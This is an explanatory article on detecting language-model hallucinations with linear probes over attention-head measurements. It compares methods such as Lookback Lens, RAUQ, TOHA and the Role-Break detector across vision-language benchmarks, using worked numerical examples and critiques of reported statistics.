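# Linear probes on attention heads as hallucination detectors

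## What are attention heads, hallucinations and linear probes?

A hallucination is plausible-sounding text, generated by a language model, that the model's input or the known facts do not support. Linear probes on attention heads are one way to detect hallucinations. Attention heads are the parallel units that carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one, and a model with seven billion parameters may have about a thousand of them. A linear probe takes numerical measurements from these heads at a given token, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the token is a hallucination. The probe does not change the model's parameters.

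Other detectors work from outside the model. *HalLoc* (2025), which presents a dataset for locating hallucinations, describes methods that use a chain of large models to break an answer into single claims and check each one against the image. A probe takes little extra compute because it uses only numbers that the model already computes, but only people with access to the model's internals can use it. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which take in an image and text and produce text. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe of this kind on six of them.

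### One decoding step

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the sequence so far, and the decoding program picks one and appends it. The usual design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. In the most common type of vision-language model, an image encoder first converts the picture into a series of visual tokens, which are combined with the words of the prompt in one sequence (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *VIB-Probe*, 2026).

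The transformer is a stack of L layers with H heads in each. Every position in the sequence carries a vector, its hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. Consider the newest position as it passes through one layer. Each head multiplies the hidden state at that position by a learned matrix to obtain a query vector q. It also multiplies the hidden state of every available position i, the newest one included, by two further matrices to obtain a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head then scores each position by comparing query with key:

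sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

Here d is the length of the key vector. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the next operation with almost no gradient to learn from. That operation, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are never negative and sum to one. Positions later in the text get a weight of zero, so a prediction depends only on what precedes it. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the result, Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, is the head output.

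In an invented example with three positions, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the head output is (0.67, 0.24). Different values would change the output but not the weights, because the weights only set how much of each position's value goes into the output.

The layer then joins the H head outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the H results. Each head's contribution can't be recovered from the sum alone. The layer adds this sum to the old hidden state. A feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, then adds its own output, and the new hidden state goes to the next layer. After the last layer, a linear map and another softmax produce the probabilities for the next token.

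LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model from 2023 that appears repeatedly in this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. Its hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so all the heads together output about 131,000. A probe can read the output of each head before the outputs are mixed, or it can read the hidden state afterwards, which is much shorter but no longer keeps the heads separate.

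### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" refers to at least two kinds of error. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) describes hallucination in language models as inaccurate factual information that existing stores of knowledge cannot support. In a model that answers questions about an image, hallucination is a wrong description of that image. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the factual errors of text-only models from failures of visual grounding, which they group into errors about objects, attributes and relations.

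A statement can meet one of these two standards and fail the other. If a summary of a newspaper article adds a correct date that the article never mentions, the date is true but the input does not support it. If the summary repeats a mistake from the article, the input supports a false statement. Some errors fit neither standard well. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" for logical slips and wrong intermediate results in mathematical solutions, where there may be no single fact to look up. In practice, a hallucinated token is one that the dataset's labelling rule marks as unsupported or false, and the other tokens that the rule covers are faithful. Results under one rule may not hold under another.

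Datasets also differ in how much text a single label covers. CHAIR, a common measure for captions from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), has two versions. One is the share of all mentioned objects that are not in the image, and the other is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the original LLaVA was asked for a brief description, 18.8% of the objects it named were absent from the image, but 62.7% of its captions named at least one absent object. Training a token detector on the caption labels would therefore mean marking many correct nouns as hallucinated.

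Finer labels reduce this problem. *MetaToken* (2024), an earlier detector for image descriptions, labels each named object 0 if it is real and 1 if it is hallucinated. "Token-level" can still mean different things. For captions, Wang and colleagues score the content words being checked. Zhang and colleagues take the model's internal state at the last token of each sentence or marked span, so one token represents the whole sentence or span. In both cases, words such as "the" usually get no label of their own.

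### The probe

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. Given n measurements r₁ to rₙ at one token, it computes a weighted sum and passes it through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe learns only the weights w and the offset b. As a made-up example, suppose two measurements are 2 and 0.5, their weights are 1.5 and −0.8, and the offset is −1. Then z is 1.6 and p is about 0.83. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for each hallucinated token and −log(1 − p) for each faithful one. A confident wrong answer adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Because z is a weighted sum of the measurements plus the offset, raising one measurement by a given amount always changes z by the same amount, whatever the others are.

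A probe with many inputs and few labelled tokens can fit chance patterns in its training data. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe of Wang and colleagues has three inputs for each head, or 3,072 weights in total, while one subset of the POPE benchmark supplies roughly 4,800 training tokens. The standard remedy is to add a penalty for large weights to the loss. Wang and colleagues use the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks all the weights and tends to spread them over inputs that carry similar information. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of inputs. This list needs careful reading because, if two heads carry nearly the same signal, an L1 probe may keep one and drop the other more or less by chance.

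A probe trained with a penalty still needs to be tested on new data. Wang and colleagues train on 80% of the images and test on the remaining 20%, and repeat this with three random splits. Splitting by image rather than by question matters because each POPE subset has six questions per image, so a random split of the questions would put the same photographs in both the training and test sets. The probe could then score well partly by recognising the activations that particular images produce.

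### Scoring a detector

A probe's user has to set a threshold score above which a token is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful token, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Many papers multiply it by 100.

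In an invented example, a probe gives two hallucinated tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful tokens scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful token. The token at 0.9 scores higher than all three faithful tokens, and the token at 0.4 scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not make the probabilities themselves trustworthy.

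AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare hallucinations are, although this matters to users. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. AUPRC averages precision over the levels of recall. In the example, a threshold that catches only the token at 0.9 gives a precision of 1. Lowering the threshold to catch the token at 0.4 also flags the faithful token at 0.7, so precision drops to 2/3. The average is again about 0.83, by coincidence.

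If there are ten copies of each faithful token, fifty of the sixty pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is still 5/6. But catching both hallucinated tokens now means flagging twelve tokens, ten of them faithful. Precision at that point is 1/6, and the average precision falls to 0.58. A detector that scores at random has an expected AUPRC close to the share of hallucinated tokens, which also falls, from 0.4 to about 0.06.

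Real results show the same gap. Wang and colleagues' probe for MiniGPT-4, another open vision-language model, reaches an AUROC of 93.1 and an AUPRC of 93.0 on POPE, where the two classes are equally large. On free captions, where most object nouns are correct, its AUROC is 94.0 but its AUPRC is only 73.7. Judged by AUROC alone, the two tasks would seem equally easy.

### Four benchmarks

Most of the figures for vision-language models come from four labelled datasets. Li and colleagues created POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer yes. Its three subsets of 3,000 questions differ in how the absent objects were chosen: at random, by how common they are in the image collection, or by how often they appear alongside objects that are in the image. Questions of the last kind, such as one about a refrigerator in a kitchen that has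 none, are the hardest.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the yes/no format to attributes and relations, with questions about the colour or number of objects or whether two of them touch. It has 1,004 images and 14,216 such questions.

On both benchmarks, researchers who test probes commonly use teacher forcing. They feed the model a chosen answer in place of the one it would have produced, and record its internal state. Wang and colleagues do this twice for each question, once with "Yes" and once with "No", so that every question supplies one faithful and one hallucinated token. The probe must take its measurements at the answer token, because everything before it is identical in the two cases. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) documents that evaluations differ in how they read a yes or no off the model's output, a problem that teacher forcing avoids. However, some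 of the forced errors are ones the model would not have made, which leaves open whether a probe that scores well on this test would also detect the model's own mistakes.

M-HalDetect, from Gunjal and colleagues, consists of 16,000 detailed descriptions of 4,000 photographs, written by the model InstructBLIP. Annotators marked segments of each description as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (subjective interpretation of the scene) or unsure. According to the original paper, the work was done by ten randomly selected annotators who had passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, though later papers describe it as expert annotation. According to Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of the segments are hallucinated.

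The fourth benchmark, COCO captions, uses about 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection, for which human annotators have recorded the objects present. The model under test writes a caption for each photograph, and a program checks the object nouns against those records, much as CHAIR does. The original CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object, uses a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and handles compounds such as "hot dog" separately. Invented colours and actions are not labelled, and Li and colleagues warn that matching by hand-written rules can misclassify objects as well. Some of a probe's apparent errors on this benchmark may therefore be errors in the labels.

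## What can be measured at a single attention head?

At each decoding step, every head produces a set of attention weights and an output vector. Together these are far more numbers than a simple probe can use well, so its builder has to choose a short summary of each head. Most published detectors measure where the attention goes, how concentrated it is, or the head output itself.

### Where attention goes

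One way to summarise a head's attention weights is to sort the available positions into groups and compare how much attention each group gets. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, did this for text-only models. They studied cases in which the prompt contains the correct facts, such as an article to summarise, and the model still writes something that the article does not support. They suspected that the model then attends less to the article and more to its own text. For each head they took the average weight on a context token and the average weight on a generated token, and combined them into a "lookback ratio":

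A(context) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ, over the N context tokens

A(new) = (1/M) Σ aⱼ, over the M tokens generated so far

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

The lookback ratio uses average attention weights, which can give a very different result from totals. In a hypothetical example, the context has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 10, and a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the context and 0.1 on the new text. The average weight is 0.0009 for a context token and 0.01 for a new one, so the lookback ratio is only about 0.08, although 90% of the attention goes to the context. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 1,010 tokens has a ratio of exactly 0.5, whatever the lengths of the context and the answer. The context's share of that head's total attention would be 0.99 and would fall as the answer grew.

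The detector averages each head's ratio over a span of text and feeds the results to a logistic regression, which has 1,024 inputs for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat answer 2,655 questions and summarise 1,000 news articles, then used GPT-4o to mark the hallucinated spans. In a pilot check on 70 summaries, GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement 97% of the time.

The probe, which uses one lookback ratio per head, reached an AUROC of 91.2 for question answering and 88.8 for summaries when it was given the marked spans in new examples of the same task. A classifier on the hidden state of the 28th layer, which is four times as long as the vector of lookback ratios, reached 91.4 and 83.3. When the detectors had to score fixed windows of eight tokens instead, hidden states did much better on the task they were trained on (97.3 against 87.1 for question answering), but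 lookback ratios did better when the detectors were trained on question answering and tested on summaries (66.1 against 57.7).

A vision-language model has more than two kinds of input to attend to. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the positions into four groups: the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the text generated so far. A head's source allocation consists of four shares, each of which is a plain sum of attention weights:

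π(s) = Σ aᵢ, over all positions i in group s

The four shares add up to one, so each head supplies three independent numbers. Each share is a total over the tokens in its group, so it depends on how many tokens the group has. An image that takes up hundreds of positions can get a large share even if no single part of it gets much attention, and the generated text's share tends to grow as the caption gets longer.

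The lookback ratio and the source allocation don't show which token within a group received the attention. Suppose a model is writing the word "dog", and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the image. The image share is 0.6 whether that attention falls on the animal or on the sky behind it. If the model attends to the right region but mistakes a fox for a dog, the shares may still look normal.

### How concentrated attention is

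Other detectors ignore the groups and measure how unevenly a head distributes its attention. A common reference point is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the T available positions a weight of 1/T. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, then takes a simple form:

D = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ / (1/T)) = Σ aᵢ log aᵢ + log T = log T − H

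The second step works because the weights sum to one, so log T comes out of the sum. H is the entropy, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, which is largest when attention is spread evenly. D is therefore zero for uniform attention and log T when all attention falls on one token. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) computes this divergence for every head and feeds the values to a logistic regression.

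The three invented weights from earlier, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have an entropy of about 0.83. Since log 3 is about 1.10, their divergence from uniform is about 0.27. Reordering the weights wouldn't change the divergence, so it doesn't show where the attention went. The divergence also depends on the length of the text. For a head that puts all its attention on one token, it is 4.6 when 100 positions are available and 6.9 when there are 1,000.

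*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses a variant of entropy, the Rényi entropy of order 2, −log Σ aᵢ². Squaring the attention weights makes the small ones count for even less, so the result depends mainly on the few tokens with the most attention.

It is less clear whether concentrated attention is a good or a bad sign. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that on HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a passage of evidence, attention in the first layer is more diffuse for hallucinated answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of this attention, averaged over the heads, gives an AUROC of 94.1 without any probe. The effect did not hold on datasets without an evidence passage. Van Dijk suggests that errors can also arise when a model concentrates on misleading tokens. A linear probe gives each head's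 divergence a single weight, so it cannot treat both high and low values as warning signs.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, measure only the weight that a head puts on the preceding token. In one example, they asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model mentioned a falcon. One head in the 29th layer put fairly high weight on the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Most of the other heads in that layer put little weight on the preceding token at any point.

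They found the same pattern in averages over whole answers. Correct and incorrect answers differed clearly at the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, but the difference largely disappeared when they averaged over all the heads in the layer. The difference was also almost entirely limited to the two most recent tokens.

Their detector, RAUQ, uses this result without any labels. In each layer it picks the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a confidence cᵢ for every token of the answer:

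cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) gᵢ cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, gᵢ is the chosen head's weight on the preceding token, and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The first token's confidence is its probability. A token's confidence cᵢ can therefore fall because the token was improbable, because the preceding token's confidence was low, or because the head's attention to the preceding token dropped. RAUQ averages −log cᵢ over the answer and takes the highest result among the middle layers.

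The attention weights account for only part of RAUQ's success. On twelve datasets with Llama-3.1 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues started from an older attention-based score and added their own components one at a time. The prediction rejection ratio, which is higher when a method is better at picking out poor answers, rose from 0.069 to 0.101 when they left out the prompt tokens, and to 0.144 when they also selected heads. The full method, which adds token probabilities and passes confidence from one token to the next, reached 0.413. For instruction-tuned models, they gave the attention term a weight of only 0.1 (α = 0.9). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular errors, most of the wrong answers that RAUQ rated as certain were common misconceptions.

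### Attention as a graph

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOHA, which summarises how a head connects a whole response to its prompt, whereas the attention measurements described so far start from one token at a time. TOHA is meant for models that answer from documents supplied in the prompt.

For each head, TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as one minus the attention weight between them, so strong attention means a short distance. It sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero, which makes the prompt a single point. It then finds the minimum spanning forest, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The head's score is that total length divided by the number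 of response tokens.

In an invented example, a response has two tokens. The first puts 0.8 of its attention on one prompt token, at a distance of 0.2. The second puts at most 0.3 on any prompt token but 0.6 on the first response token, so its shortest link is to that token, with a length of 0.4. The lengths add up to 0.6, and the score is their average, 0.3. If neither token had a strong link at this head, the score would be close to 1.

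TOHA responds to the strongest single connection, so unlike a sum of the attention on the prompt, it treats thinly spread attention as weak. A response token that gives 0.05 of its attention to each of twenty prompt tokens puts all its attention on the prompt, but its shortest link still has a length of 0.95. Ignoring the links inside the prompt also helps detection. When Bazarova and colleagues used a spanning tree of the whole graph, the AUROC on the conversational dataset CoQA fell from about 90 to 75 for one model and 60 for another.

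TOHA doesn't train a classifier, but it uses a small set of labelled answers to choose heads. It ranks the heads by how much higher they score on hallucinated answers than on supported ones, keeps at most ten, and averages their scores. Several of the chosen heads copy earlier text. Fifty labelled answers were enough for stable results. With Mistral-7B, TOHA reached an AUROC of 96 on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD and 89 on CoQA, but only 66 and 60 on two summarisation sets. The gap was similar with Llama-2-7B.

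### The head output

A head's output, Σ aᵢvᵢ, includes what the head takes from each position, which the attention weights leave out. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detectors that transfer between models, describes the usual design, in which each of the H heads in a layer outputs d/H numbers, where d is the length of the hidden state. This is typically 64 to 128 numbers per head.

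In the earlier invented example, the output was (0.67, 0.24), and most of it came from the first position, whose value was (1, 0). If that value were (0.01, 0) instead, the output would be about (0.01, 0.24). The first position would still get two thirds of the attention but would contribute almost nothing. Any measurement based only on attention weights would be the same in both cases.

The output, conversely, mixes weights and values. A head may average hundreds of value vectors into 128 numbers, and many combinations of weights and values give the same result. The share of attention on image tokens, for example, can't generally be worked out from the output. A linear probe can estimate it only if the values from image tokens differ from the others in some consistent direction.

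The numbers in a head output also have no fixed meaning across heads, so the fifth number from one head has no particular relation to the fifth number from another. If we multiply all of a head's value vectors by an invertible matrix, and its block of the layer's output matrix by the inverse, the two changes cancel. The model's predictions stay the same, but every number in the head output may be different. An image share of 0.6, by contrast, means the same thing at every head.

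Despite that shared meaning, heads aren't interchangeable. Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed the lookback ratio for the same hallucinated token at all 1,024 heads in each of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same numbers of layers and heads. The correlation between values at matching positions was 0.04. At one position, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B.

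In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) used a validation set to find the best head in each of five text-only models. They compared a linear probe on that head's output with one on the last layer's hidden state, both taken at the end of the answer. On average over three question-answering datasets, the hidden-state probe scored higher with Llama 7B (77.7 against 64.0), Vicuna 7B (88.4 against 78.0) and Alpaca 7B (85.2 against 81.2). The single-head probe scored higher with Gemma 2B (73.5 against 70.2), and the two scored almost the same with Llama 3.1 8B. These results are weak evidence about head outputs in general, because a probe can read all of them at once, as Zhang and colleagues' VIB-Probe does with a non-linear classifier.

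### Six measurements with the same probe

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, datasets and classifiers differ. In the supplement to their paper, Wang and colleagues removed most of these differences by keeping the linear probe, standardisation and data splits fixed and changing only the numbers taken from each head. The table gives the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B. "Image peak" is the largest attention weight on any image token divided by the total attention on the image.

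| Measurement | Numbers per head | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source allocation | 3 | 96.97 | 98.11 | 85.27 | 93.11 |
| Image share | 1 | 96.26 | 96.75 | 83.38 | 91.87 |
| Divergence from uniform | 1 | 95.47 | 95.87 | 82.45 | 90.40 |
| Image peak | 1 | 94.39 | 94.09 | 80.18 | 88.43 |
| Full head output | 128 | 95.86 | 97.47 | 83.47 | 92.24 |
| Value-vector norm | 1 | 53.81 | 58.70 | 66.43 | 75.85 |

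Source allocation came first in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Over all 24, it led the image share by an average of 1.6 points and the full head outputs by 0.9. On POPE, linear probes on the image share alone and on divergence from uniform both scored above 95, only 0.7 and 1.5 points behind source allocation. Wang and colleagues call the four-way division "uniquely enabling" and describe it as the only per-head measurement that makes hallucination linearly readable, which is stronger than their figures support.

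The gap was smaller still when they trained probes on each of the four shares separately and averaged the results over the six models. On POPE, the share of the user's text reached 96.1 on its own, against 96.5 for the full set. The best single share was 0.7 points behind the full set on AMBER, 1.7 on M-HalDetect and 1.4 on COCO captions. The user's text did best on the two yes/no benchmarks, POPE and AMBER, the generated text on M-HalDetect, and the image on COCO captions. This variation is a better argument for keeping all four shares than the claim of uniqueness, since nobody has to know in advance which share will matter.

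The full head outputs won the other three comparisons. With Qwen3.5 they scored 98.79 against 98.59 on AMBER and 97.72 against 96.11 on COCO captions, and with InstructBLIP they scored 96.63 against 96.42 on AMBER. Most of these margins are small, as are several of the margins by which source allocation won. With Qwen3-VL on M-HalDetect, source allocation led by 0.05 points, while the standard deviation across data splits was about 0.9. Wang and colleagues ran significance tests comparing their detector with rival detectors, but none on this set of measurements.

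The head outputs may also score lower because the probe overfits, rather than because they contain less information. They give the probe far more inputs than a POPE subset has training tokens, so it may be fitting chance patterns. The AMBER results are consistent with this. AMBER supplies more than four times as many training tokens, and there source allocation leads head outputs by an average of only 0.2 points, compared with 1.7 on POPE. However, the two benchmarks also use different questions, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data. Their results do show that three numbers per head can match or slightly beat 128 when labels are limited.

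Only the value-vector norm clearly failed, scoring near chance on the yes/no questions. A norm is the length of a vector, so it doesn't show where the attention went or the direction of what the head copied. It is unclear which vector Wang and colleagues measured, because the supplement uses the same symbol for the value vector and the full head output. They also left out two measurements that had worked in text-only models, the lookback ratio and the attention to the preceding token, so we can't use their comparison to rank source allocation against either one.

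## How does a detector built on per-head deviations work?

Wang and colleagues compare each head's image share, the fraction of its attention that goes to the image, with that head's own average on faithful tokens, which they call its faithful role. Each head needs its own baseline because an image share of 0.30 is high for a head that usually gives the image 0.05 of its attention but low for one that usually gives it 0.60. They call departures from these roles on hallucinated tokens "Role-Break", and their detector is a linear probe on those departures.

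### From attention weights to a probability

The detector first records every head's source allocation at the token it is scoring. This allocation describes attention from the token's position to earlier positions, and the model computes it only when it takes the token as input to generate the next one. In live use, the score would therefore come one step after the token, but the model would not have to process the text a second time.

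The next step needs labelled training data. For each head, Wang and colleagues average the four shares over the faithful training tokens to get the role, and take the standard deviation as the head's usual spread. They leave out hallucinated tokens and all test images. Here is the comparison for one invented head:

| | System prompt | Image | User's text | Own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
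| Usual spread | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Current token | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Deviation | −0.4 | −2.5 | +0.7 | +4.0 |

Each deviation is the current share minus the role, divided by the spread. For the image, this is (0.20 − 0.40) / 0.08 = −2.5. The image has lost half its usual share, and the text the model has written so far has gained about as much. The shares of the system prompt and the user's text both changed by 0.02, but the user's text has a larger deviation because its share usually varies less at this head.

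Because the shares add up to one, one of the four is redundant. A linear probe on all of them would have no unique set of weights, since adding 5 to each of the four weights and subtracting 5 from the offset leaves every prediction unchanged. Dropping one share would solve the problem. Wang and colleagues instead convert the four shares into three log-ratios:

u₁ = √(3/4) · log[(system · image · user)^(1/3) / own]

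u₂ = √(2/3) · log[image / (system · user)^(1/2)]

u₃ = √(1/2) · log[system / user]

The first log-ratio compares the whole input with the model's own text, the second compares the image with the text of the prompt, and the third compares the system prompt with the user's text. When one side of a comparison covers several shares, the formula uses their geometric mean. This is a version of the isometric log-ratio transform, a standard tool for data made up of shares. It loses no information, because we can recover the four shares from the three log-ratios.

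For the current token in the example, the geometric mean of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.12 is about 0.189. The logarithm of 0.189/0.40 is −0.75, and multiplying it by √(3/4) gives u₁ = −0.65. The other two log-ratios are 0.07 and 0.60. The shares in the head's role would give 0.12, 0.68 and 0.78 for the same three log-ratios.

Logarithms measure relative change, so a share that doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one that doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. This can bring out changes in a source that gets little of the head's attention, but it also magnifies noise there. Zero has no logarithm, so Wang and colleagues add a tiny constant to every share and rescale the four to sum to one again.

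The detector then standardizes each log-ratio, like the shares in the table, by subtracting its mean over the faithful training tokens and dividing by its spread. Suppose the means are 0.12, 0.68 and 0.78 and the spreads are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. The current token then has deviations of about −3.1, −3.1 and −0.7. The model's own text is getting unusually high attention compared with the input, and the image unusually low attention compared with the prompt's text, while the balance between the system prompt and the user's text is close to normal. The square roots in the formulas cancel out because they multiply both the difference from the mean and the spread.

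Finally, the detector joins the deviations of all heads, in a fixed order, into one deviation vector of 3LH numbers. The vector has 3,072 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 4,800 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 heads. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty gives each number a weight. If the weights for the invented head were −0.02, −0.01 and 0.005, this head would add about 0.09 to the sum z. With everything else at zero, the probability of a hallucination would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, so a confident prediction would need contributions from many heads if their weights were this small.

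Subtracting the role makes the inputs easier to interpret but has almost no effect on the predictions. The probe standardises all its inputs again before training, using the mean and standard deviation of all training tokens, which cancels any earlier shift or rescaling. If r = (u − μ)/σ, then standardising r gives the same numbers as standardising u. In tests by Wang and colleagues, subtracting the role from each head's unprocessed shares and dividing by the spread changed the AUROC by less than 0.1 points in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Switching to log-ratios added 0.15 points on average and never more than 0.7, whereas keeping the heads separate made a large difference everywhere. Someone who needs only the predictions could skip the roles and logarithms and train a probe on the unprocessed shares.

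### Do heads have stable roles?

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the probe's success depends on roles, even if the probe itself can do without them. They looked for roles in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer vision-language model, using captions of 500 COCO photographs and 9,000 POPE questions about the same photographs. They divided the faithful tokens at random into two halves, computed every head's role in each half and correlated the results. The correlation was at least 0.9999 for both models on both tasks. For the spreads, it was at least 0.9987. The differences in role between heads were 98 to 853 times as large as the error in estimating a single head's role.

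These figures show that heads differ and that their averages are easy to estimate, but they are less remarkable than they look, because an average over thousands of tokens is stable even when single tokens vary a great deal. If a head's image share has a spread of 0.08, its average over 9,000 independent tokens has an error of 0.08/√9,000, or about 0.0008. If the average image share typically differs by 0.25 from head to head, the ratio of that difference to the error is about 300, and four times as many tokens would double it. A detector has to judge one token at a time, so how far a single faithful token usually deviates from the head's role matters more.

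The tests on hallucinated tokens are more informative. A word late in a caption may deviate from the role merely because there is more generated text to attend to, so Wang and colleagues paired each hallucinated token with the nearest faithful token in the same caption. For each head, they averaged the difference in attention shares over the pairs and divided it by the standard error, which gave a map of where hallucinated tokens differ. They made separate maps from two halves of the data and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity ranged from 0.757 to 0.996.

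The differences were also concentrated in certain heads. The 10% of heads that stood out most in one half of the data accounted for 21% to 33% of the total squared difference in the other half, compared with 10% to 12% when the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the differences. Removing the normal effect of position from the data changed both results by only about 0.03. Hallucinated tokens therefore differ from faithful ones in a repeatable pattern, which is necessary for a weighted sum to detect them.

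This pattern is an average, and individual hallucinations can look very different. Wang and colleagues sorted the hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions into three clusters: one with unusually low attention to the image, one with unusually high attention to the image, and one with unusually high attention to the model's own text. A rule that flagged only low attention to the image would miss many of these words.

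### Accuracy and size

Across six models and four benchmarks, the Role-Break detector reaches an average AUROC of 93.23, with each probe trained and tested on the same model and benchmark. The average is 96.95 on the yes/no tasks, POPE and AMBER, and 89.52 on generated text, where hallucinations are rarer and the AUPRC is 77.44. On POPE's hardest subset, the probe scores 94.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 87.0 for MiniGPT-4. LLaVA-1.5-7B's probe scores 98.2 on the subset with randomly chosen objects.

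Wang and colleagues ran several other detectors on the same data splits. VIB-Probe, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a neural network to compress all the head outputs into 256 numbers before classifying them. DHCP, from 2025, is a neural network that takes the pattern of attention on the image as input. MetaToken combines simple statistics about the token with measurements of attention. The hidden-state probe is a logistic regression on the model's last layer, and the simplest method uses only the probability the model gave the token. The table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over the six models, and its size for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

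| Detector | Inputs | Parameters | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-Break | 3,072 | 3,073 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 84.4 | 94.6 |
| VIB-Probe | 131,000 | 135.3 million | 95.1 | 96.3 | 82.8 | 93.1 |
| MetaToken | 1,034 | 1,035 | 92.7 | 95.6 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
| Hidden-state probe | 4,096 | 4,097 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 74.9 | 90.6 |
| DHCP | 590,000 | 75.5 million | 91.5 | 93.9 | 74.6 | 79.5 |
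| Token probability | 1 | 0 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 49.2 | 52.3 |

The Role-Break detector had the highest AUROC in 21 of the 24 combinations, but its average lead over VIB-Probe was small, at 1.39 points. VIB-Probe, which has about 44,000 times as many parameters, won the other three. Counting each of the three data splits separately, the Role-Break detector beat VIB-Probe in 64 of 72 comparisons, for which Wang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. This p-value overstates the certainty because the test treats the 72 comparisons as independent, even though the three splits reuse the same labelled tokens and the six models were given many of the same photographs.

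Which detector does better may also depend on how much training data there is. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on M-HalDetect, Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 89.98 for VIB-Probe. Wang and colleagues got 82.57 when they ran it, and 85.19 for their own detector. On COCO captions, VIB-Probe scored higher in the rerun (91.01) than in the original paper (75.24). Zhang and colleagues had the full M-HalDetect collection, with 12,800 descriptions for training, while Wang and colleagues used captions of 786 images. A shortage of examples probably hurts VIB-Probe, which has 135 million parameters, more than Wang and colleagues' probe, which has 3,073. The results are good evidence that the small probe can match the large one when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence that it would still do better with more labels.

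As of October 2026, the Role-Break detector appears to have no published code and no independent replication. All of its scores come from the group that designed it.

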